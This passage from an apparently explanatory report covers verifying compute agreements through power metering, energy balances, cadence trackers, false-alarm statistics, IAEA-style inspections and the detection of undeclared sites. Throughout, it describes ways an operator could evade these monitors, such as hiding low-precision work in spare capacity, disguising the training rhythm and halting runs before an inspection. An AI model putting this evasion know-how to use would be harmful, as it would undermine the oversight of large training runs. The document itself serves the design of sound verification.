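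The price of a hidden operation needs more care. Dividing a chip's total energy by its operations would charge each one a share of the overhead, which the chip pays anyway. The researchers instead added different amounts of 8-bit work to otherwise identical ten-second periods and measured how much the energy rose. The increase followed a straight line at 0.53 picojoules per operation, and they used the lower confidence limit of 0.51. An A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit ones, so γ is 2. The other two values are

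s = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 = 2.14,

b = 41.2 W/(0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 0.26.

This gives

β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) = 1.16.

| Capacity used by declared work | Cap from spare energy | Cap from spare time | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

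In the worst case, then, a verifier with a perfect power meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's maximum output in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip is free 58% of the time and can run 8-bit operations twice as fast as operations in the declared format.

Requiring operators to keep their chips fully busy with declared work would reduce β in theory. But Baker and colleagues note that good training software typically achieves about half of a chip's theoretical maximum, and at h = 0.5 the formula still gives β = 1.

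Hidden training is somewhat easier for a verifier to detect. Training a leading model usually requires 16-bit numbers, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham do not consider 8-bit integers viable. If the hidden work also uses 16-bit numbers, each operation costs at least 0.76 picojoules and γ falls to 1, which gives a β of 0.66. Using the speeds they measured instead of the rated speeds also lowers the original figure, from 1.16 to 0.91.

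The value of 1.16 is an upper limit, and its worst-case assumptions may not all hold for any single job. The researchers also tested real schedules against the alarm rule. The schedule that hid the most without triggering the alarm performed hidden operations equal to 0.41 of the chip's declared-format capacity. The formula allows 0.72 at the same level of declared use, so it overstates what this schedule could hide. Another schedule might hide more, and the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16. The hidden operations in this test were a benchmark calculation and did not train a model.

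### Why honest runs are easier to count

Two small experiments from 2026 estimated the size of training runs from power quite accurately, which seems at first to contradict this result. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* used a small single-board computer and reports an average error of 4.5% over 21 training-like jobs. *FLOP Around and Find Out LLM Training Workload Size*, a follow-up on two V100s (an older Nvidia data-centre chip), reports a median error of 12.9% from power alone over 88 jobs. Adding data on memory and chip-to-chip traffic made the simple formula less accurate, while a small neural network reduced the error to 10.4%.

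Both experiments kept the energy per operation nearly constant. All jobs on a given machine used the same number format, kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time, and resembled the jobs the researcher had used to calibrate the estimate. A company checking its own reported totals could work under similar conditions.

Accuracy fell when the researcher altered the V100 runs to distort the estimate. The most effective method raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. The neural network had been the most accurate on unaltered runs, but its estimates were the easiest to distort. These errors are shares of a run's own operations, so they are not directly comparable with β. They also cover only the alterations one person tried, whereas β is meant to cover every combination of costs within the measured ranges.

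### Re-running the declared work

Because the balance treats declared work as a fixed quantity, an operator could declare work that never ran and use its energy allowance for something else. As in Shavit's scheme, a verifier can check for this by repeating parts of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust. For training, Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the steps between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the model). For inference, the verifier would regenerate the answers to a random sample of requests. The cluster would report only whether the results match.

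Matching results do not prove that the declared amount of computing was necessary. The operator might count the same job twice or submit a program that contains unnecessary calculations. Baker and colleagues propose searching for near-duplicates and unused calculations, and asking for intermediate results as well as final ones. They consider unused calculations the hardest of these problems.

Honest training also complicates the count, because developers often repeat some calculations to save memory. The chips then perform more operations, and use more energy, than the mathematics of the run requires. If the verifier ignores these repeats, an honest operator cannot account for all the energy it used, but Scher and Thiergart point out that a generous allowance for them could cover prohibited work.

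Repeating a computation honestly may still give slightly different results, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. For inference, Baker and colleagues think that fixed random seeds, fixed batches and integer arithmetic could make the results match exactly. For training, the verifier would have to accept small differences. Some experiments found these to be much smaller than the traces left by cheating.

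*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check an operator's declarations against what happened at the site. A device at the edge of the cluster would record a time-stamped fingerprint of all data entering and leaving, and the operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. The proposal is still a schematic design. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2025 that partial re-running itself was one to five years away. Re-running also requires the operator to entrust its code and models to the shared cluster.

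By re-running the declared work, the verifier can also measure how much energy it uses, including the effect of the actual data. The range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules then shrinks to the difference between the verifier's chips and the operator's. On three other A100s, Kimpson, Baker and Graham found energy figures that agreed within 2 to 3%. They assume a slightly larger difference of 0.05 picojoules, which reduces s from 2.14 to about 0.10 and β from 1.16 to 0.34. For chips from different manufacturers, they consider a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which would give a β of 0.54, but they have not measured this difference.

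This improvement depends on knowing the clock speed of the operator's chips. If they run at a different speed and voltage from the verifier's, the energy use measured in the repeat could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and β would return to about 1. Re-running would still help confirm the declaration, but it would hardly reduce the uncertainty in the energy balance.

No method of independently checking the clock speed is ready for use. Eventually, a chip could report it with a trustworthy signature, the site could lock it under the verifier's control, or an antenna beside the rack might pick it up from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Software inside a data centre can already read the clock speed. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) estimates arithmetic throughput from it and a counter of how busy the chip's matrix units are. But a verifier who cannot trust the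 operator's on-chip counters cannot use that estimate.

### What further assumptions buy

The remaining reductions come from assumptions about what an operator would want to hide. The lowest-energy operations in the A100 measurements multiplied zeros, which produces nothing useful. A more realistic test therefore ran one layer of the language model Pythia-6.9B on data from real text, in mostly 8-bit arithmetic. The lower-energy of its two configurations used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times the earlier minimum. If all hidden work uses at least this much energy per operation, β falls from 0.34 to 0.071.

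A chip that works throughout the observation also cannot have the low overhead of a cold chip. Excluding the cold states narrows the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and brings β to 0.059.

| What the verifier knows or assumes (cumulative) | β | Status at present |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 | Methods of confirming it are still immature |
| Energy cost known from re-running at the same clock speed | 0.34 | Impossible without a way to check the clock |
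| Hidden work costs at least as much as the measured language-model layer | 0.071 | Unproven assumption |
| The chip is never cold | 0.059 | Plausible for a busy chip |

The assumption behind 0.071 accounts for most of the improvement below 0.34 but has little support. Two configurations of one layer cannot establish the minimum energy needed for all useful computing, and an operator has good reason to look for computation that uses less. For hidden training in 16-bit numbers, the researchers also give a value of 0.23, which does not need this assumption about the layer but still requires re-running at a known clock speed.

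Overhead accounts for about 70% of the uncertainty remaining at the last step. Measuring overhead directly with a trusted on-site instrument would reduce β to about 0.030.

### From one chip to a site

All the values of β come from A100s in a single computing centre. The formula applies to other hardware, but newer chips support other number formats and would need new measurements. The energy readings also came from the chips' own counters, which is acceptable in a laboratory but not under an agreement. An outside meter would include losses in the power supply and possibly the cooling, which would widen the range of plausible overhead and raise β.

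Baker and colleagues expect that a few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, but the verifier would then have to subtract the consumption of all the other equipment. A sensor for every chip would avoid this but might require redesigning the servers.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham do not give a bound on hidden computation for a whole site. A site's chips share power supplies and cooling, and the operator decides how to divide the declared work among the chips. How those choices affect the total is an open question.

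At their rated speed, 10,000 A100s can perform about 8 × 10^24 16-bit operations in 30 days. As a rough estimate, if the value of 1.16 applied to the whole site and 8-bit operations counted the same as 16-bit ones, the hidden work that the verifier could not exclude would reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, in about 32 days. At 0.059, it would take about 21 months.

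### Why power shows the kind of work better than the amount

Nuclear inspectors also compare a measured total with a declared one, but their uncertainty comes mainly from their instruments, so better instruments help them. The energy balance leaves a β of 1.16 even with a perfect meter, because the uncertainty lies in the conversion from energy to operations. It is as if nuclear inspectors could weigh every container but the operator could secretly vary how much plutonium each kilogram held. Watching for longer does not solve the problem either, because β is a share of capacity and the hidden work it permits grows every day.

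The cadence tracker avoids this conversion. If every operation in a training run used twice as much energy, the swings on the meter would be twice as large, but their rate would not change, so the tracker would still follow them. An estimate of the number of operations would be wrong by a factor of two. An operator can also disturb the rhythm, but the one strategy that seriously weakened the tracker required 93 to 267% more computing in small tests. By contrast, the energy per operation can change with little effect on speed.

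The rhythm does not show how much arithmetic takes place in each cycle. The size of the swings is measured in watts, and converting watts into operations raises the same difficulty as before. If an operator is allowed to train models only below a certain size, detecting a training run therefore does not show whether the operator has kept to the limit.

A detailed power trace might eventually help limit the amount of hidden computation too. If the energy per operation could change freely from moment to moment, the trace would contain no more information about the number of operations than the total energy does. But real chips can change their power and clock speed only at a limited rate, and an operator could commit to a schedule of declared jobs in advance. Kimpson, Baker and Graham expect that a verifier who modelled these constraints could exclude more hidden work, but they have not calculated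 how much.

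## How many false alarms, and what to do with them

The cadence tracker scores a site's power use in five-minute windows, 288 of them a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it wrongly flags an honest site about 2.9 times a day, or 1,050 times a year. Across 100 such sites, it would raise 288 false flags a day, far more than any inspectorate could investigate in person.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is not unusual. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives it as an example of a suitably small false-alarm probability for the agency's own tests. At that rate, a reprocessing plant that draws up one material balance a year would have a false alarm only about once a century. The data centre would have far more because it runs about 105,000 tests a year.

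### Why most flags would be wrong

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common hidden training is, which nobody knows. Suppose it occurs on one site-day in 1,000 and fills the whole day. Those 1,000 site-days contain 288,000 windows, 288 of them with training. A tracker with a 96% detection rate flags 276 of the training windows and also flags 1% of the other 287,712, or 2,877. So 276 of its 3,153 flags, about 9%, are correct.

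If b is the share of windows with training, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

P(training | flag) = b·d / [b·d + (1 − b)·f].

Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8.8% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

People tend to forget about b when they judge a test, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small network that logs a million entries a day, 20 of which come from two break-ins. If a detector flagged all 20 and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless entries, 66% of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be correct.

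Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms. Studies of power stations, factories and ships suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Under a treaty, false alarms could do more damage, because each one also casts suspicion on a government.

In the example, a window without a flag lowers the chance of training from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 25,000, assuming the operator isn't hiding anything. With the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried, which the tracker detects in 27% of windows, the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,350.

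*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond. Waiting suits a verifier of data centres rather well, because a large training run goes on for weeks, whereas a break-in may touch only a handful of log entries. In the example above, the tracker raises about 276 flags on the day with training and about three on any other day.

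### Adding up the evidence of a day

The simplest way to use this difference is to count flags. If the windows are independent, an honest site collects ten or more flags on fewer than one day in 1,000. A site that trains openly collects that many in about an hour.

Kimpson and colleagues tried a counting rule on simulated 24-hour traces, but their main results come from a test that also takes account of how high each window scores. It compares each window with 5,000 simulated windows from sites without the large training run, and gives it a p-value:

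p = (1 + number of those 5,000 windows that score at least as high) / 5,001.

If 49 of the 5,000 score as high, p is about 0.01. The test then turns each p-value into a factor

e = 1/(2√p),

multiplies the factors together as the windows come in, and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

| p-value of each window | Factor e | Windows in a row needed for an alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
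| 0.0002 (the lowest possible) | 35 | 2 | 10 minutes |
| 0.01 | 5 | 5 | 25 minutes |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 9 | 45 minutes |
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 16 | 80 minutes |
| 0.25 | 1 | never | – |
| 0.50 | 0.7 | never | – |

Each window with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so it reaches 625 after four windows and 3,125 after five. A single window with p = 0.10 would never raise a flag at a 1% false-alarm rate, but 16 in a row are enough to raise one.

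The threshold of 1,000 comes from Ville's inequality, a 1939 result about fair gambling games. At an honest site, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 1/(2√p) over that range is exactly 1. The product therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and stakes everything on a fair game each round. The inequality shows that the chance of this gambler ever holding 1,000 coins is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the game lasts. The verifier can therefore check the product after every window and stop as soon as it reaches 1,000, whereas with the counting rule it has to fix the length of the observation in advance.

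Kimpson and colleagues ran the test on 2,000 simulated days without the large training run and got three false alarms. The false alarm rate was therefore 0.15%, with a 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.44%, which includes the intended 0.1%. The counting rule raised two false alarms on the same days but caught fewer of the hidden runs.

They then simulated 200 day-long runs under each of the two disguises that had hidden the most windows. Against the less effective disguise, the test caught 68% of runs within an hour, 95% within three hours and all of them within six. Against the more effective one, it caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. In 25 of the 26 runs it missed, the product does not grow on average, so the test would miss them however long it ran. To get this chance of escape, an operator has to do 93% more computing, a figure measured in small-scale training.

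The table shows how waiting a day affects the share of alarms that are correct. The first column of results covers single windows and open training, and the second covers whole days and the best-hidden runs.

| Site-days with hidden training | Single windows (96% detection, 1% false alarms) | Day-long test (87% detection, 0.1% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 90% |
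| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 8% |

Raising the threshold from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the permitted rate of false alarms tenfold and adds little delay. A run whose windows all have p = 0.01 needs just one more window to trigger an alarm, and a run that builds up evidence slowly takes about a third longer to detect.

A verifier that watches for years also has to decide when to restart the test. At an honest site, a typical window shrinks the product by about 18%, which brings it to roughly 10⁻²⁴ after one day. A covert run that began the next morning would first have to reverse that decline. Page's test avoids this problem by keeping its statistic from falling below zero, but adding a floor here would void the guarantee. Restarting the test each day is simpler. Each site then has up to a 0.1% chance of a false alarm every day, so 100 sites would produce about one every ten days,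 or one a week at the rate found in the simulation.

### When honest windows resemble each other

This all assumes that an honest site's p-values are independent. Kimpson and colleagues kept the small background jobs at each simulated site the same all day, which could have made the windows correlated, but the number of false alarms was still close to what was expected. They warn that the assumption may hold less well at a real site, for instance if some background load persists for weeks, and they advise the verifier to calibrate the test on windows from the site itself.

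Calibration accounts for loads that are always present, but intermittent loads are harder to handle. Suppose an honest site runs a rhythmic job one day in 20, and windows from those days score higher than all others. If the recordings include such days in the right proportion, 5% of the reference windows contain the job. Every window on a day with the job then has a p-value of at most 0.05, so the test raises an alarm within 45 minutes on each of those days. This makes the false-alarm rate 5% instead of 0.1%. Each p-value is correct on its own, because 5% of all honest windows have p-values of at most 0.05, but those windows all occur on the same days.

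The verifier could compare whole days with whole days, which requires no assumption about the windows within them. But to find a threshold that one honest day in 1,000 exceeds, it would need to record about 1,000 honest days, whereas the 5,000 reference windows take only 17 days to record.

### Honest loads with a training rhythm

Random noise produces a predictable number of false alarms. Legitimate computing with a timing pattern like that of training is a bigger problem, because it may set off an alarm every time it runs, and observing it for longer makes the alarm more certain.

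Batch inference is probably the most common case. An operator summarising a large collection of documents or evaluating a new model can send the requests in equal batches, and the chips then repeat the same cycle of computing and data transfer for hours. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a group of servers handling only prefill could also fall into a regular cycle when demand is steady. Ordinary inference can also become regular if software sends the requests at fixed intervals.

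Some rhythms come from the hardware. Kimpson and colleagues measured an oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz on an A100, inside the tracker's search band, and traced it to the card's power management. It appeared whenever the load varied, but not when the chip was idle or under constant load. Such oscillations should matter less at a large site, where they would partly cancel out. If 10,000 cards each swing by 30 watts independently, the total swings by about 3 kilowatts, compared with 2.55 megawatts for a synchronised training run on the same number of chips. Oscillations caused by a single controller that governs the power of a whole hall would not cancel out.

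More elaborate detectors do not solve the problem. The researchers gave a simulated verifier three other methods. Two combine eight measures of rhythm and waveform into a single score, and the third is a random forest that looks at the shape of the waveform. All three separated training from ordinary inference perfectly. They then tried five loads that were not training:

- a job that goes through every step of training and throws away the result;
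- a job that computes gradients but never updates the model;
- a non-AI calculation with a similar cycle;
- an oscillating power controller;
- inference with requests that arrive in regular waves.

Each of the three methods classed at least 97% of the traces from every one of these loads as training.

No method that uses only the power trace can avoid this, because any detector must flag two loads equally often if they produce the same traces. A faster sensor closer to the chip can tell some of these loads apart, since batch inference has no optimiser update. But it would not help with the first job on the list, which performs the update like any other training run. An operator with something to hide has no reason to run that job, although a test of new hardware might look much like it.

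Gravitational-wave astronomers also get false alarms from vibrations in their own instruments. They keep a catalogue of the known frequencies and discard any candidate signal that matches one. A verifier could compile a similar catalogue for each site, as Kimpson and colleagues suggest, but it would need access to the hardware. It would also have to keep checking the excluded frequencies, because an operator who knew the catalogue could hide computing there.

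In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on network security, Sommer and Paxson argued that abnormal behaviour is hard to detect when permitted behaviour is open-ended. Kimpson cites them to support requiring the operator to declare every job, a rule that recorded baselines already depend on. The verifier would then expect the nightly batch job and could record its rhythm beforehand. An undeclared batch job would still rightly cause an alarm.

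### One monitor for every chip

False alarms add up quickly when each chip has its own monitor. Kimpson's recorded-baseline monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

That figure is very uncertain because it is based on one alarm. The true number could easily be anywhere from 600 to 54,000. The figure also comes almost entirely from an idle chip. For declared inference, the recording is too short to rule out as many as 630,000 alarms an hour across the site.

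If false alarms arrive at random at a rate of r an hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT), where e here is the base of natural logarithms. This chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3. So T hours of clean recording without an alarm show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than 3/T.

| What the verifier wants to show | Recording needed without a single alarm | Equivalent |
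|---|---|---|
| One site has at most one false alarm in 1,000 days | 3,000 site-days | 30 days at 100 sites |
| 100,000 chips have at most 100 false alarms an hour | 3,000 chip-hours | 30 hours on 100 chips |
| 100,000 chips have at most one false alarm an hour | 300,000 chip-hours | 3 hours on all 100,000 |
| 100,000 chips have at most one false alarm a day | 7.2 million chip-hours | 3 days on all 100,000 |

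One alarm during the recording raises the required length by more than half. Even three days is demanding, because the verifier has to know what all 100,000 chips are doing throughout, or it can't call the recording clean. Three days is also too short to reliably capture anything that happens once a month. Simulated recordings are easy to produce and can be any length, but they include only the sources of false alarms that someone thought to simulate.

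A verifier can, however, consider alarms together rather than one by one, because large training runs occupy thousands of chips at once. If the site has 11,000 false alarms an hour and each lasts ten seconds, about 31 chips are in alarm at any moment. If the alarms are independent, that number would rarely exceed 50, whereas a hidden run on 1,000 chips would push it past 1,000. By this estimate, even a rather noisy monitor would be good enough for a large site. The estimate again depends on independence, and a software update or power disturbance could set off thousands of monitors together.

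*Integrated Process Monitoring based on Systems of Sensors for Enhanced Nuclear Safeguards* (2014) proposes counting unexplained events at a nuclear plant as "anomalies unaccounted for", by analogy with material unaccounted for. The method converts these events into the largest amount of plutonium they could represent, and raises an alarm only if that amount reaches a set level. In the paper's example, plutonium leaves the plant in a waste stream because the fuel has not fully dissolved, a loss that is hard to detect by accountancy alone. Combining several sensors with knowledge of how the plant operates improved detection and reduced false alarms, even when some readings were unreliable.

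For a data centre, the equivalent unit would be chip-hours. With 31 chips in alarm at any moment, the unexplained time adds up to about 275,000 chip-hours a year. An A100 at its rated speed would need 8.9 million hours to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. An operator could therefore hide at most about 3% of such a run among a year's false alarms. The share would be larger for newer, faster chips. The verifier could leave most of these alarms alone and act only when the total unexplained time grew.

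### Following up an alarm

With 100 sites, the day-long test would raise 37 false alarms a year at its target rate and 55 at the rate found in simulation. An international inspectorate could manage either number. Legitimate computing with a regular rhythm might add many more, so the first steps of any follow-up have to take little effort, and more demanding steps should come only when those fail to explain the alarm.

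Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not in itself mean that the operator has broken the agreement. The cause may be innocent, such as a mistake or a necessary departure from the declared work. The IAEA distinguishes several stages. An "issue" is anything that needs clarification. A "discrepancy" is an inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors observe, and is resolved if the operator can explain it satisfactorily. An "anomaly" is either an unusual condition that might result from diversion or anything else that keeps the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state.

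The easiest step is to check a second sensor. In the earlier example, a flag from the tracker has a 9% chance of being right. Suppose the second sensor detects 90% of training with 1% false alarms. If the two sensors' errors are independent, a flag from both is right 90% of the time. If the same batch job tends to disturb both, so that the second sensor also flags 20% of the tracker's false alarms, a flag from both is right only 30% of the time.

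The second sensor should therefore measure something other than the rhythm of the power supply. Traffic between groups of chips is a good candidate, because training moves much more data than inference does. Measuring it would clear most batch inference in minutes. It would be less useful for a scientific simulation, whose chips may also exchange a lot of data.

An operator who learns of an alarm before explaining its activity can tailor the explanation to fit. Nuclear inspectors address this problem with "mailbox declarations". At some plants, the operator sends operating data to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time, for instance every day, and inspectors later arrive at short notice to check the data against what they find. A data centre could submit its job schedule in the same way, along with planned maintenance and the grid company's requests to reduce load.

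Software could make the comparison. *Processing Large Sensor Data Sets for Safeguards* (2012) describes a Sandia system that compares sensor readings with those expected from the process and the operator's declarations. Sandia demonstrated the system on simulated data from a tank at a reprocessing plant and suggested that the system could also trigger random inspections.

If the records include a job that could explain the alarm, the verifier can have it run again. Rerunning a sample of the job on a trusted cluster shows whether it gives the declared results, and a meter on that cluster shows whether it has the right rhythm. A small cluster may not reproduce the rhythm, though, because it depends on the hardware and the number of chips. Having the operator repeat the job on the original machines, with an inspector present, may be more convincing. Even then, a match proves only that the declared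 job can produce such a rhythm, not that it was running when the alarm went off.

An inspection is the last resort. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection where a plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, but it may carry out some routine inspections without notice. If its information is inadequate, it can consult the state about a special inspection, which may give it access to more places and documents. Where a state has accepted the stricter rules of an additional protocol, inspectors already at a site can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice. The state may ask for "managed access", which protects commercial secrets but must still let the inspectors answer their question. This would be essential in a building that holds model parameters and source code.

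Advance notice of an inspection matters far more for computing than for plutonium. If eight kilograms of plutonium are missing, an inspector can still detect the loss a week later, but an operator can stop a training run in seconds and move the saved copies of the model elsewhere. An inspector who arrives the next day may find every chip busy with declared work. The verifier would therefore need people on site unless the evidence survived until inspectors arrived, either in the verifier's sensor recordings or in something like the random snapshots of chip memory that Shavit proposed.

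Some alarms will remain unexplained after these steps, so an agreement should specify in advance what happens next. The IAEA treats refusing access, making significant unreported changes to a plant's operation and tampering with the agency's equipment as possible anomalies in themselves. A similar rule would keep an operator from benefiting from staying silent about an alarm. But the timetable would have to be shorter than the IAEA's. The agency usually reports inspection results to the state within 60 days, and by the earlier estimate, 10,000 A100s running at their rated speed could perform 1.6 × 10^25 operations in that time.

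## Undeclared sites and runs split between providers

A verifier who doesn't know where the chips are, or who is using them, cannot meter them. The remaining baselines describe how much power a region normally uses, what an ordinary commercial building looks like from above, or how much computing a cloud customer usually rents.

### One load in a region and at a substation

Grid companies forecast demand to schedule power stations, and their forecasts can serve as a baseline. If a region uses 30 gigawatts and the forecast is accurate to within 2%, or 600 megawatts, an undeclared 100-megawatt data centre is a sixth of that error. The table treats the error as a standard deviation and uses the detection formula from nuclear accounting, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The figures for the city and the substation are invented.

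| Place of measurement | Usual load | Forecast error | Chance of detecting an extra 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 30,000 MW | 600 MW | 7% |
| City | 3,000 MW | 90 MW | 30% |
| Substation | 50 MW | 5 MW | almost 100% |

Averaging about 390 days of data would raise the 7% to 95% if the regional errors were independent from day to day. But a forecaster who underestimates local economic growth will predict too little demand every day. Forecasters also refit their models to recent demand, so after some months the hidden site's demand becomes part of the baseline.

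A very large site might still show up in the national electricity figures of a smaller country. The biggest planned site mentioned in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* would need 3.3 gigawatts, about 0.5% of the power supply in the United States but 9% in the United Kingdom.

A 100-megawatt site would triple the usual load at the substation, an increase nobody could overlook. The local utility would know about the site anyway, because it has to build the connection. The verifier would need to find out what the new customer does.

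### Customers that look like a data centre

Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night, while an AI data centre usually has a high, flat load. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists many other customers with high, flat loads, including smelters, chip factories, paper mills, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. The US government's energy statisticians have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A new flat load of 100 megawatts at an American substation could easily be another mine. A hidden site drawing 100 kilowatts, enough for about a hundred H100s, would be one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

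Billing meters are too slow to show the training cycle. A faster instrument at the substation might detect it, as one did at the data centre in Virginia, but a verifier would first need a reason to monitor that substation.

Utilities already search for one kind of hidden computing, the illicit cryptocurrency mine. Where miners steal their electricity, a utility can look for them with a balance much like the one for plutonium:

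unexplained energy = energy delivered to an area − energy billed there − normal losses in the wires.

Suppose a utility delivers 5,000 megawatt-hours to a district in a month, bills its customers for 4,300 and normally loses 250 in the wires. The missing 450 megawatt-hours correspond to a constant load of about 625 kilowatts. This comparison can reveal only stolen electricity. If an AI operator pays its bills but misdescribes its business, no electricity is unaccounted for, so the utility would have to check what its large customers actually do.

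### Sites with their own power stations

Some data centres hardly use the grid. In *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection*, Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield describe the early months of Colossus, a data centre that xAI built in 122 days, according to Epoch AI. It had 15 gas turbines with a capacity of 150 megawatts and a grid connection of only 8 megawatts, so its load at the local substation would have looked like that of a modest industrial customer.

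Long waits for grid connections are making data centres with on-site generation more common. Morstyn and colleagues cite a forecast by Bloom Energy that by 2030, 27% of data centres will be powered mainly by on-site generation, up from 1%. Bloom sells on-site generators, so it has an interest in a high figure.

On-site generation leaves other evidence. At an efficiency of 35%, turbines that produce 150 megawatts of electricity burn gas at a rate of about 430 megawatts, and a supplier has to deliver and bill that gas. The turbines' exhaust stacks are visible from above. In the United States, the turbines also require an air-quality permit, and applications often include the address, the owner and the number of buildings. These permits can help identify a company that follows local rules but hides its training, but a government is very unlikely to publish a permit for a secret site.

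### Looking for training in power-plant output

Large fossil-fuel plants in the United States report their output and emissions hourly. *The Hidden Environmental Footprints of Large-Scale AI Training* (Choi, 2026) uses these reports to test whether plants supplying two Google data centres generated more electricity while Google was probably training its models. The periods tested were November 2021 to February 2022 for the language models GLaM and PaLM in Oklahoma, and May to August 2023 for Gemini 1.0 in Iowa.

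The nearest plant on the map doesn't necessarily respond to a data centre's demand, so Choi inferred electrical closeness from prices. When a power line is full, electricity becomes dearer on one side of it than on the other. Places whose congestion prices rise and fall together therefore probably sit behind the same bottlenecks. Choi reduced the price histories to at most ten common patterns and described each place by a list of numbers, φ, for how strongly it follows each pattern. The closeness of plant i to the data centre r is

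(φᵢ · φᵣ) / (|φᵢ| |φᵣ|),

which is 1 for places with identical patterns and around 0 for unrelated ones. Plants above 0.67 counted as close. Those between −0.1 and 0.1 served as the comparison group.

The baseline is a weighted mix of distant plants, with weights chosen so that the mix follows the close plants as well as possible before training began. If N is the output of the close plants and D that of the mix, the estimated effect in month t is

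(Nₜ − Dₜ) − (weighted average of N − D before training).

In the months with statistically significant results, each nearby coal plant emitted between 105,000 and 160,000 tonnes more carbon dioxide than this baseline. Gas plants showed no comparable rise. Choi attributes the difference to training's need for constant power, which coal plants are suited to supply.

The study assumed dates and places that Choi pieced together from announcements, press reports and the known locations of Google's chips. It therefore does not show that anyone could find a training run in such data without knowing when and where to look. A blind search that tested 500 places each month for a year would run 6,000 tests, and about 300 would raise false alarms at the usual 5% significance level.

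I also doubt that training caused most of the effect. In November 2021, the two nearby coal plants in Oklahoma together emitted about 302,000 tonnes more than the baseline. At roughly one tonne per megawatt-hour, a typical figure for coal, that equals about 420 megawatts of extra generation throughout the month. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 chips, and the cluster it later unveiled in Oklahoma had about 9,000. Even at a generous one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the whole cluster would have drawn about 9 megawatts.

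Oklahoma has only two close coal plants and Iowa has three, so a single plant returning from repairs could produce a jump of this kind. The Oklahoma results also depend on the scale used for emissions. When Choi measured them in tonnes, November, January and February were significant at the 5% level, but on a logarithmic scale only December was.

Legitimate new industry also complicates detection. Choi had to rule out other new customers near each data centre. One was a cryptocurrency miner in the same Oklahoma industrial park as one of the data centres, and its first 10 megawatts came online only in spring 2022. A verifier would need similar local knowledge for every alarm.

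### Data centres seen from above

A verifier can buy satellite images without the suspected country's permission, but getting electricity records requires help from a utility that the country's government may control. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group uses satellite images to catalogue AI data centres. The researchers look for a large building with cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have.

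They usually start from a tip. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. They then use permits and company statements to find details that the images cannot show.

Analysts can also estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, this mistake led the researchers to an implausible first estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard buildings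 have no obvious outside cooling, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites on three continents, and on 3 December the group estimated that it covered 46% of global capacity, with a range of 30 to 79%. This figure is not a detection rate, because many of the owners had announced their sites and Epoch AI mostly leaves out smaller and older ones by choice.

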